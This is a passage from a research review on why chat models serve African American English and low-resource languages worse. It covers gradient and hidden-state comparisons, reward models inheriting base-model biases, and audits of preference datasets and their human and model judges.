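Yang then asked whether a base model would learn similar things from the two versions of a problem. A gradient is a list with one number per parameter, giving how quickly the loss would change if that parameter changed. Training moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, so two texts with similar gradients push the model in similar directions. The usual comparison is cosine similarity:

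$$\cos(g_1,g_2)=\frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\|g_1\|\,\|g_2\|}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the gradients' lengths. The result is 1 for gradients in the same direction, 0 for gradients at right angles and −1 for gradients in opposite directions. Full gradients have billions of entries, so Yang compressed each into 8,192 numbers in a way that roughly preserves these similarities.

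The gradients for the SAE and AAE versions of the same problem had an average similarity of 0.35, compared with 0.57 for two different SAE problems. By this measure, changing the dialect altered the update more than changing the problem did.

The result is less strange than it sounds, because the "unrelated" SAE texts all came from ReDial. Two ReDial problems can share a format, a formal style and stock phrases, and next-token training depends heavily on such things. Damaged text gave similar results:

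| Change to the SAE problem | Perplexity relative to SAE | Gradient similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Replace 5% of characters | 1.36 | 0.50 |
| Insert random characters (5%) | 1.58 | 0.47 |
| Drop 15% of characters | 2.06 | 0.36 |
| Rewrite in AAE | 1.65 | 0.35 |
| Capitalize letters at random | 1.41 | 0.34 |
| Capitalize every other letter | 0.92 | 0.29 |

(The perplexities are medians over a larger set of models that includes chat versions.)

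Every change lowered the similarity below 0.57, so the measure responds much more to the surface of a text than to its meaning. Capitalizing every other letter changed the gradient most, although it slightly lowered the text's perplexity per token. Perplexity per token can be misleading when a change breaks words into many small pieces. Translating the problems into Khmer cut their perplexity to 0.38 of the SAE level, but the models are unlikely to know Khmer better than English.

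A different update isn't necessarily worse, because a model that has seen little AAE has more to learn from it and its gradient should differ. Comparing the gradients of unrelated AAE problems with each other would help explain the difference. If they were also highly similar, the gradients would mostly reflect the difference between the two styles.

Yang also checked whether gradient similarity was related to correct answers and found a correlation of −0.01 over the nine models. Yang takes this as evidence that difficult problems don't explain the mismatch. But it also means the mismatch isn't related to which problems the models get wrong, which weakens the case that it causes the accuracy gap.

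Hidden states, the numbers a model calculates at each layer as it processes a text, have the same weakness as evidence. Yang averaged them over each text and used cosine similarity to compare dialect and SAE versions in base and chat models. Similarity was low at the first layer, rose quickly in the middle layers and fell again near the output, where the model predicts the next token. At the last layer, dialect texts were generally closer to SAE than damaged or translated texts were. Yet AAE lowered accuracy on ReDial more than damage or translation did, so greater similarity to SAE in the hidden states didn't mean a smaller loss of accuracy.

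A simple classifier could also identify from a chat model's hidden state whether a problem was in AAE or SAE. It was right at least 99% of the time with normal tokens and 86% with single characters. A model has to distinguish the dialects to write AAE on request, so this isn't a fault in itself.

### What reward models inherit

Developers build reward models from language models, so a reward model may start with biases that don't come from preference judgments. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this for values in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They used ten leading reward models, six built from Llama and four from Gemma, to score one-word answers to 54 questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Yang later used this method to score dialect words.

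The words came from a dictionary that psychologists had validated. Some relate to individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", and others to relationships, such as "love" and "family". The Llama reward models ranked achievement words higher and relationship words lower than the Gemma models did. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever. The effects were medium-sized, with Cohen's *d* of about 0.4.

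Earlier versions of the models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words. It appeared in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B and in their base models, which had no post-training.

Reward models from different developers differ in many ways, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own, starting from the same two small chat models and using identical preference pairs and settings. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models was widest at the start, shrank over the first 4,000 of roughly 9,600 training steps, and then stayed about the same.

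More training data reduced the difference between reward models built from Llama and Gemma. Using a second dataset, the researchers trained on 13,000 to 106,000 preference pairs and concluded that it took about 100,000 to overcome most of the difference. The choice of dataset had little effect. But a reward model built from Qwen 2.5 3B still strongly preferred relationship words after training on the largest amount of data. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed a lot after more than 630,000 pairs, although that team used a method designed to preserve more of the original language model.

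The controlled comparison is good evidence that identical judgments can produce different reward models, but it has limits. The researchers trained only a small set of added parameters, which may preserve more of the original behaviour than full training would. They started from chat models that had already had some post-training, and they scored one-word answers about values rather than full replies in several languages or dialects.

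If a reward model inherits its base model's weaknesses in particular languages, the two models aren't separate explanations for a quality gap. Shen and colleagues blamed pretraining when the reward model did no better than guessing in low-resource languages, but they didn't test this by rebuilding it on a better base model.

If the same rule holds for language, the amounts of data are discouraging. For example, if overcoming a base model's leaning takes 100,000 relevant pairs, a dataset of that size with 1% of its pairs in Swahili would supply only 1,000. Applying the rule to language is speculative, because ability in a language may respond to training very differently from a leaning toward the word "freedom".

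However, reward models don't always inherit the base model's dialect preference. In Yang's tests, Ai2's two 8-billion-parameter Llama reward models favoured opposite dialects, apparently because post-training had reversed that preference.

### Pretraining text and performance across languages

The case for inheritance is stronger for languages, because the amount of text varies far more and some researchers have changed it on purpose.

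In Chen and Jumelet's grammar test, base models were about 6 points more accurate for each tenfold increase in a language's text. By that estimate, accuracy would be about 18 points lower in a language with a thousandth as much text as another. The amount of text and the model's size together explained 53% to 65% of the variation within each family.

The relationship between a language's share of web text and translation quality is still strong in finished models. *M-GATE* (2026) had current models translate the same sentences into 29 languages. Translation scores correlated at 0.86 with the logarithm of each language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. German scored 0.88 out of 1, and Fijian scored 0.29.

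Common Crawl is only a stand-in for pretraining data, which most developers keep secret. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimated the real mixture by having models generate random text and counting the languages. It found a much larger share of English than in Common Crawl. Languages with more text online also tend to have more example replies, more annotators and better translation software, so a correlation in finished models can't isolate the effect of pretraining.

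*Language Exposure Matters* (2026) avoids some of these problems by varying the shares of English, Dutch and Chinese in the pretraining text of small models. Before fine-tuning, a language's share explained about half the variation in its scores. Afterwards, it explained 37% of the variation in English and Dutch and only 14% in Chinese. This suggests that later training can weaken the link between a language's share and its scores. But the models were tiny, the fine-tuning was not preference fine-tuning, and studies of this kind normally use different tasks before and after fine-tuning.

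A language can have a small share of the training data and still have a lot of text. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that adding English didn't harm other languages as long as the model still got enough text in them. A developer can therefore use a mostly English mixture without necessarily making the model worse at Hindi. If very little text exists in a language, cutting the English raises that language's share but doesn't add any text.

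Text in other languages can help too. *ATLAS* (2025) used 774 training experiments to estimate how much each of 38 languages benefits from training on each of the others. This transfer may explain why some languages do better than their own share predicts. Maltese, for example, scored about 0.74 in *M-GATE* despite having one of the smallest shares. But Maltese is also an official EU language, so models may have had many good translations to learn from.

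Evidence is weak on whether pretraining in a language matters more than post-training in it. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025), which introduced the grammar test, compared two multilingual models with Llama 3 8B. EuroLLM significantly outperformed Llama in 19 of the 32 languages in its pretraining (59%), and Aya did so in 8 of the 18 languages in its post-training (44%). With so few languages, this difference could easily be chance, and the models also differ in other ways.

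### How an inherited gap can grow

Preference training can change the size of a gap that exists in the base model. Equal rewards can widen the gap, as in the earlier example with good and bad replies in Swahili. A reward inherited from the base model can widen it further, because the base model's preferences then affect training through both the starting model and the reward.

Suppose the reward model scores quality, $q$, but also favours whatever the base model finds probable:

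$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how strong this leaning is. If the starting model is close to the base model, the ideal RLHF solution becomes

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; \exp\!\left(\frac{q(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\propto$ means "proportional to". Take two equally good wordings of a reply, one standard and one in dialect, to which the base model gives 90% and 10%. If $\alpha$ is zero, training leaves these shares alone. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.1, the exponent is 2, so the odds go from 9 to 1 up to 81 to 1 and the dialect wording falls to 1.2%. Nobody would have judged it worse.

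None of the studies covered here measured $\alpha$ for dialect wording. Zhou and colleagues' results on reply probability and reward scores give mixed evidence on whether $\alpha$ is positive.

Chen and Jumelet have more direct evidence that gaps can grow, though for post-training as a whole. They compared the base and post-trained versions of Gemma 4 31B on individual sentence pairs. On 14.5% of all pairs, the base model preferred the grammatical sentence and the post-trained model didn't. The reverse happened on only 2.9%. The losses were mostly on pairs where the base model's preference had been weaker. Of the pairs the base model got right, the post-trained model got 8% wrong in the languages with the most text and 25% wrong in those with the least.

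Weaker knowledge in the base model doesn't fully explain those losses. With several features of the sentences held constant, along with how sure the base model had been (its margin between the two sentences), the odds of losing a pair were still 2.3 to 4.3 times as high in the languages with the least text. This was true in all six model families.

Margins may be less informative in those languages, however. In Gemma 3 27B, a tenth of their pairs had a margin of at least 5 nats in favour of the wrong sentence, so some of the right answers with large margins were probably right by chance. Any change to the model could easily make those answers wrong.

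The six base models had broadly similar accuracy, so base ability doesn't explain why post-training reduced TinyAya's above-chance score by an average of 1.4% and Gemma 4's by 30.9%. The ranking of languages by loss also differed considerably between model families, with an average rank correlation of 0.21. Choices after pretraining can also help a language, as Dhaliwal and colleagues found when they added languages to SFT.

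Nobody has yet varied a dialect's share of the pretraining data, as researchers have done for languages. Yang trained no models, so the higher loss on AAE text and the accuracy gap on ReDial could have a common cause without one producing the other. To measure how much of the later gap comes from pretraining, researchers could train one copy of a base model further on AAE text and another on the same amount of SAE text, then give both the same post-training.

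## Audits of preference data and of the people who judge replies

Most open preference data is in English. In the three training mixes that researchers have checked for dialect, fewer than 1% of prompts have a detectable dialect feature, and a language model made most of the judgments. Developers described their human judges in some detail in 2022 but have published little about them since. There is good evidence that ratings of dialect depend on what the judges know about it, but a search found no experiment that changed only the human judges, retrained a chat model and measured the quality gap.

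### What the open datasets contain

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares its dataset with eight earlier general-purpose ones, of which only Open Assistant covers several languages. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes Community Alignment, a later dataset of preferences that researchers at Meta collected in five countries. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) reports on votes from a public website, run by the French government, where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. PRISM, from 2024, is in English but has judges from many countries.

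| Dataset | Size | Languages | Source of prompts | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 160,000 pairs | English | Crowdworkers | Crowdworkers in the United States |
| UltraFeedback | 64,000 prompts | English | Public prompt collections | GPT-4 |
| Tülu 3 mix | 354,000 pairs | Mostly English | Public prompt collections | Mainly GPT-4o |
| OLMo-2 mixes | Over 120,000 pairs each | Mostly English | Public prompt collections | Mainly GPT-4o |
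| PRISM | 68,371 scored replies | English | Participants | 1,500 crowdworkers |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 pairs | 20% in 13 languages other than English | ChatGPT users | Over 6,400 paid annotators |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 comparisons | English, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi | Annotators' conversations, some with shared prompts | 3,603 people in five countries |
| compar:IA | Over 250,000 votes | 89% French, 9% English | Visitors | The same visitors, unpaid |

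A multilingual dataset can have very little data in a given language. Chinese makes up 30% of the multilingual part of HelpSteer3-Preference, or about 2,400 pairs, and Indonesian 2%, or about 170. Arabic, Hindi and Swahili are missing. Wang and colleagues sampled languages in proportion to their share of ShareGPT, whose conversations end in April 2023, so the mixture reflects who was using ChatGPT at that time. compar:IA had received only 384 prompts in Arabic by February 2026.

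Dialect is even rarer in preference data. Kou and colleagues searched the prompts in three preference mixes for the features of AAE and Singlish that their software detects most reliably. They found at least one of these features in 0.81% of prompts in the mixes for OLMo-2-1B and OLMo-2-7B, and in 0.64% of prompts in the mix for Tülu 3.

Even these shares are probably too high. An AI agent checked eight of the detected prompts and judged at most two to be real dialect. Some of the others were fragments such as "gon na", created when software split a word. In a set of 120,000 prompts, 0.81% is about 970, and if only a quarter of those are real dialect, about 240 remain. Eight prompts is a tiny sample, though, and the detection software also misses many dialect features.

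Collecting more chatbot conversations may not yield many more AAE prompts. Kou and colleagues also searched about 163,000 opening messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The software detected AAE in 0.50% of them, but a panel of experts confirmed only 3 of the 13 detections it checked. Kou and colleagues estimated the true share at about 0.12%. Some AAE speakers may write to chatbots in standard English, and others may use AAE features that the software doesn't look for. A developer who wants thousands of AAE prompts would probably have to ask speakers to write them.

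The few AAE prompts in the OLMo-2-7B mix don't clearly teach a model to avoid AAE either. The preferred and rejected replies had the same density of AAE features in 87% of cases, and the average difference was consistent with zero. This fits the earlier suggestion that models learn a general preference for edited prose and apply it to dialect.

### Labels that came from another language

Developers often get preference data in a new language by translating English pairs. In an Arabic translation of UltraFeedback, the labels come from GPT-4's comparisons of the original English replies, and nobody judged the Arabic versions. Such labels can still teach a model to prefer correct answers to wrong ones, but they contain no information about which Arabic reply sounds more natural. If the translator garbled the better reply, training on the label rewards garbled Arabic.

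Native data avoids this problem. In *INDOPREF*, Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) collected 522 Indonesian prompts, many of which native speakers wrote from scratch. Two groups of native speakers rated five models' replies to each prompt, scoring relevance and fluency separately. The two groups agreed closely on both, which suggests that fluent judges can rate fluency consistently.

Reward models and judge models did much worse on the IndoPref pairs than on translated ones. The 14-billion-parameter version of R3, an English-trained judge model, agreed with the Indonesian speakers on 71.9% of pairs, but it averages about 88% across all the languages in M-RewardBench. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 74.3%. Translation is only one possible reason for the gap. All the IndoPref replies come from fairly capable chat models, so the better reply is often harder to pick, and an English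 test built the same way might produce similar scores. Wiyono and colleagues didn't train a chat model on their data, so their argument that native data is better for training is plausible but untested.

Translating the judge models' instructions into Indonesian also lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 69.8% to 63.5% but hardly changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

Native speakers don't necessarily write about their own culture. To build CARE, a dataset of questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) searched Aya, a large collection of questions and answers by native speakers. Only 457 of its 14,210 Arabic examples related to culture. Many of the rest were general questions, such as how many hearts an octopus has.

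### Replies that judges never get to choose

A judge can choose only from the replies on offer. Zhang, Milli and colleagues studied this problem by surveying 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, separately from the dataset itself. Participants chose among replies that expressed different values, such as religious tradition or individual freedom. Opinions varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave 21 language models the same prompts in English, and the models' replies matched only 41% of people's preferences.

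Preference data is usually built by sampling several replies independently from one or more models. On average, only 15% of sets of four replies sampled this way contained a reply with traditional values. Asking one model to write four replies representing diverse values raised the share to 60%. Standard training methods, including DPO and GRPO, could hardly teach a model the less common values from PRISM's original replies, but did much better with the more varied replies. Recruiting a more diverse group of judges therefore achieves little if all the replies are alike.

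The same problem probably applies to dialect, although the study didn't test it. Chat models almost never answer in AAE by default, so an AAE speaker comparing two replies is nearly always choosing between two in standard English. The speaker can pick the more helpful one, but that choice can't show whether a reply with some AAE in it would have been better or worse.

### Who the human judges were

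The best-documented group of annotators is the roughly 40 contractors OpenAI hired to work on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports a survey that 19 of them answered. The percentages for nationality fit 18 answers: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of seven other countries. The share of Americans was higher in OpenAI's previous project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), where 45% of the annotators who answered a similar survey were American and 30% were Filipino.

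Figures on annotator demographics are easy to misread. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reports that 53% of the InstructGPT annotators were based in Southeast Asia, but that figure comes from a question about ethnicity. Some Bangladeshi annotators may have chosen "Southeast Asian" because the published list of answers has no South Asian option.

The contractors judged mostly English text. A language detector labelled about 96% of the project's data as English, and the researchers thought the true share might be 99% or more. They told contractors to skip tasks they weren't qualified to judge, but contractors sometimes used a translation service to evaluate simple requests in languages they didn't speak. Someone relying on a translation can check whether a reply answers the question but not whether its original wording is natural.

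OpenAI also selected contractors partly by how often they agreed with its researchers about which reply was better, with a flexible cutoff of 75%. This removes careless people, but can also remove careful people whose preferences differ from the researchers'. Usually only one contractor judged each comparison, so nobody would have noticed if a speaker of another variety would have disagreed.

Anthropic's annotators for HH-RLHF all lived in the United States. According to Chalkidis, 68% were White and more than 70% had a university degree. *PRISM-X* (2026) reports that PRISM's 1,500 participants came from 75 countries. They included samples matched to the British and American populations by age, gender and ethnicity. But PRISM recruited only people who spoke English, according to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Its data can therefore show how a Kenyan and an American differ about an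 English reply, but not how well either would judge a reply in Swahili.

HelpSteer3-Preference had annotators from 77 countries and regions, and those who worked on its multilingual part had to be fluent in the language. compar:IA requires no account, so little is known about its voters. Schools and universities use the site widely, and many of the votes may come from pupils.

### What developers disclose now

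Chalkidis examined public documents on six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, up to GPT-5 in August 2025. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had ever described their preference data in detail, and all three gave much less detail about later models.

Meta reported about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, but not how many annotators made them or what their backgrounds were. It tested some annotators on grammar and writing style, which could favour people with strict views about standard English, though the tests may have applied only to those who wrote example replies. Anthropic wrote that it had used "some non-English human feedback data" for Claude 2, without giving an amount. For Claude 4, it said only that outside companies manage the people who do this work. Chalkidis found no information about who judged replies for Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen.

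The documents for GPT-5 and Claude 4 don't explain how the developers used human preferences, or whether they used any. The developers may collect excellent data from native speakers in many languages, but outsiders can't check.

### Judgments by models

Language models, rather than people, judged the replies in UltraFeedback and the preference mixes for Tülu 3 and OLMo-2. GPT-4 made every judgment in UltraFeedback, and its ability is uneven across languages and dialects. A group of human annotators will usually include people with different blind spots, whereas a single judge model can repeat the same mistake throughout the data.

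GPT-4 is also known to rate its own replies, and those of models trained to imitate it, higher than others. Wang and colleagues point out a related problem with RewardBench, where GPT-4 labeled which reply was better for some of the Chat-Hard prompts. A reward model trained on GPT-4's judgments therefore gets credit for agreeing with GPT-4. M-RewardBench, a translation of RewardBench, probably inherits the problem. If GPT-4 undervalues a certain kind of reply, a reward model can learn that error and still score well.

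### Nationality, fluency and attitude are different things

Discussions of annotators often treat nationality as if it determined everything else about them. But a Nigerian annotator may speak Yoruba or not, and may like Nigerian Pidgin or think it has no place in writing. An extension of the Bradley–Terry model helps to separate these factors. For a judge $j$,

$$\Pr(j \text{ prefers } y_1 \text{ to } y_2) = \sigma\Big(f_j\,\big[q_j(x,y_1) - q_j(x,y_2)\big] - p_j\,\big[A(y_1) - A(y_2)\big]\Big)$$

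Here $q_j$ is how good the judge would find a reply if they understood it fully. It depends on the judge's values and knowledge, which may vary with nationality. The judge's fluency in the language of the replies, $f_j$, ranges from 0 for no understanding to 1 for full fluency. As before, $A$ is 1 for a reply in AAE and 0 for one in SAE, and $p_j$ is the judge's penalty for AAE.

Suppose one reply is better by 2 points and neither is in AAE. A fluent judge picks the better reply 88% of the time, and a judge with a fluency of 0.25 picks it 62% of the time. If the better reply is in AAE, the other is in SAE, and the penalty for AAE is 3 points, fluent judges pick the better reply only 27% of the time.

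Adding more judges of the same kind reduces errors when the judges are poor readers but increases them when the judges dislike AAE. If three judges vote independently, the majority is right 68% of the time with poor readers, up from 62% for a single judge, and 18% of the time with judges who dislike AAE, down from 27%. More labels from people who dislike a dialect therefore make the wrong answer look more certain. Enough labels from poor readers will reveal the right order, although a reward model trained on them will learn too small a margin between good and bad replies.

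Quality control can have the same effect. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues collected three to five ratings of each pair, kept the three that agreed most closely and discarded pairs on which even those three differed widely. This is a sensible way to remove mistakes, but if four annotators find a reply unprofessional and the fifth, who speaks the dialect, finds it natural, the fifth rating is the one most likely to be dropped.

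Disagreement of this kind is common. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, cite an analysis of two preference datasets in which more than 30% of examples had conflicting judgments. Fewer than a quarter of those conflicts were plain errors. They recommend publishing every annotator's rating, which would at least let researchers check whether speakers of a variety disagree with the majority.

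### Evidence that judges' knowledge and tastes matter

The clearest evidence about attitudes to dialect is older than chat models. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied datasets in which people had labelled tweets as toxic or offensive, in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. Tweets with features of African American English (AAE) were more likely to have these labels. Classifiers trained on the data learned the pattern and were up to twice as likely to label a tweet as offensive if it was in AAE.

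In a later experiment, the researchers told some annotators that a tweet was probably in AAE, which made them significantly less likely to call it offensive. This information changed the ratings without any change in who the annotators were or where they lived. Better instructions might therefore remove part of a dialect penalty at little cost, even if a developer can't recruit many AAE speakers.

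But rating tweets is different from comparing an assistant's replies. The most direct risk for preference data is that judges find an AAE message offensive and therefore prefer a refusal. Kou and colleagues found evidence against this in OLMo-2-7B, which after DPO refused to answer 12% of real AAE tweets and 17% of their standard English translations. GPT-4o made most of the judgments for that model, so human judges might have produced a different result.

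Judges' tastes in vocabulary can also influence a model. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, investigated why chat models use words such as "delve" and "intricate" so often. They looked for words that Meta's Llama may have come to favour through preference fine-tuning, then asked people to choose between versions of a text, as annotators would. Participants tended to prefer the versions with those words.

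Juzek and Ward suggest that annotators and users may have different expectations about wording. This could explain why a model sounds unnatural to many users even though annotators sincerely chose the replies they preferred. But the study used people's choices to simulate annotation and didn't compare chat models trained on judgments from different countries, so it is weak evidence for the popular idea that "delve" comes from the English of annotators in a particular country.

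In the five-country survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, people within the same country differed so much that knowing a judge's nationality would be little help in predicting which values that judge wanted in a reply.

### Training on native speakers' ratings

CARE comes closest to testing whether native judges produce a better chat model. Guo, Naous and colleagues collected 3,490 questions about customs, social norms, proverbs and similar subjects. Two native speakers of Chinese, two of Arabic and five of Japanese rated replies from 1 to 10 for how well they suited the culture. A second group of nine speakers rated a sample of the same replies and agreed closely with the first.

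The researchers used DPO to train four models to prefer the highest-rated reply to the lowest-rated one. The table shows average scores out of 10 on 150 new questions about each culture, in its own language, before and after training:

| Model | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49 → 6.89 | 5.33 → 5.84 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 → 4.88 | 3.30 → 3.86 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
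| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.28 → 7.61 | 4.61 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.97 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.38 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

All the averages rose, though Mistral's hardly moved in Chinese and Japanese. Guo, Naous and colleagues conclude that models with a stronger start benefit more. Mistral's results fit that conclusion, but Llama started well behind Gemma and Qwen in all three languages and gained more than either in each. A weak start may leave more room for improvement if the model has some usable knowledge of the culture.

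The CARE data also worked better than general preference data with 3 to 17 times as many examples, much of it translated from English. This is encouraging for developers with small budgets, since the training set had only 644 questions in Arabic and 757 in Japanese. But the two kinds of data differed in their questions and replies as well as their judges, and training on cultural questions should help with cultural questions whoever rates the replies. The scores also don't include English, so they can't show whether a gap with it narrowed.

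### The experiment that is missing

None of the studies here changes only the people who choose between the replies while keeping the prompts, the replies and the starting model the same. Samuel and colleagues' Norwegian experiment and Anugraha and colleagues' training runs come closest, but they changed the judge model, not the people, and neither shows a clear effect on the gap with English.

PRISM can't easily supply the missing evidence, even though it links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. Each participant rated replies in their own conversations, so comparing two groups of judges also means comparing different prompts. Community Alignment is more promising because at least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of replies. Where people from different backgrounds judged the same sets, researchers could train a separate reward model on each group's choices and measure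 how much the models differ. However, a few thousand sets may be too few to train a good reward model.

For dialect, researchers would need new judgments. They could collect pairs of replies to AAE and SAE prompts, including some replies in AAE, and show the same pairs to three groups: AAE speakers, non-speakers, and non-speakers given the kind of explanation that Sap and colleagues tested. They would then train three copies of one SFT model, each on one group's choices, and have a separate panel of AAE and SAE speakers rate the results. If the copy trained on the informed non-speakers' choices did as well for AAE users as the one trained on AAE speakers' choices, developers could fix much of the problem by changing the instructions they give annotators. Otherwise, they would have to hire more AAE speakers as annotators.
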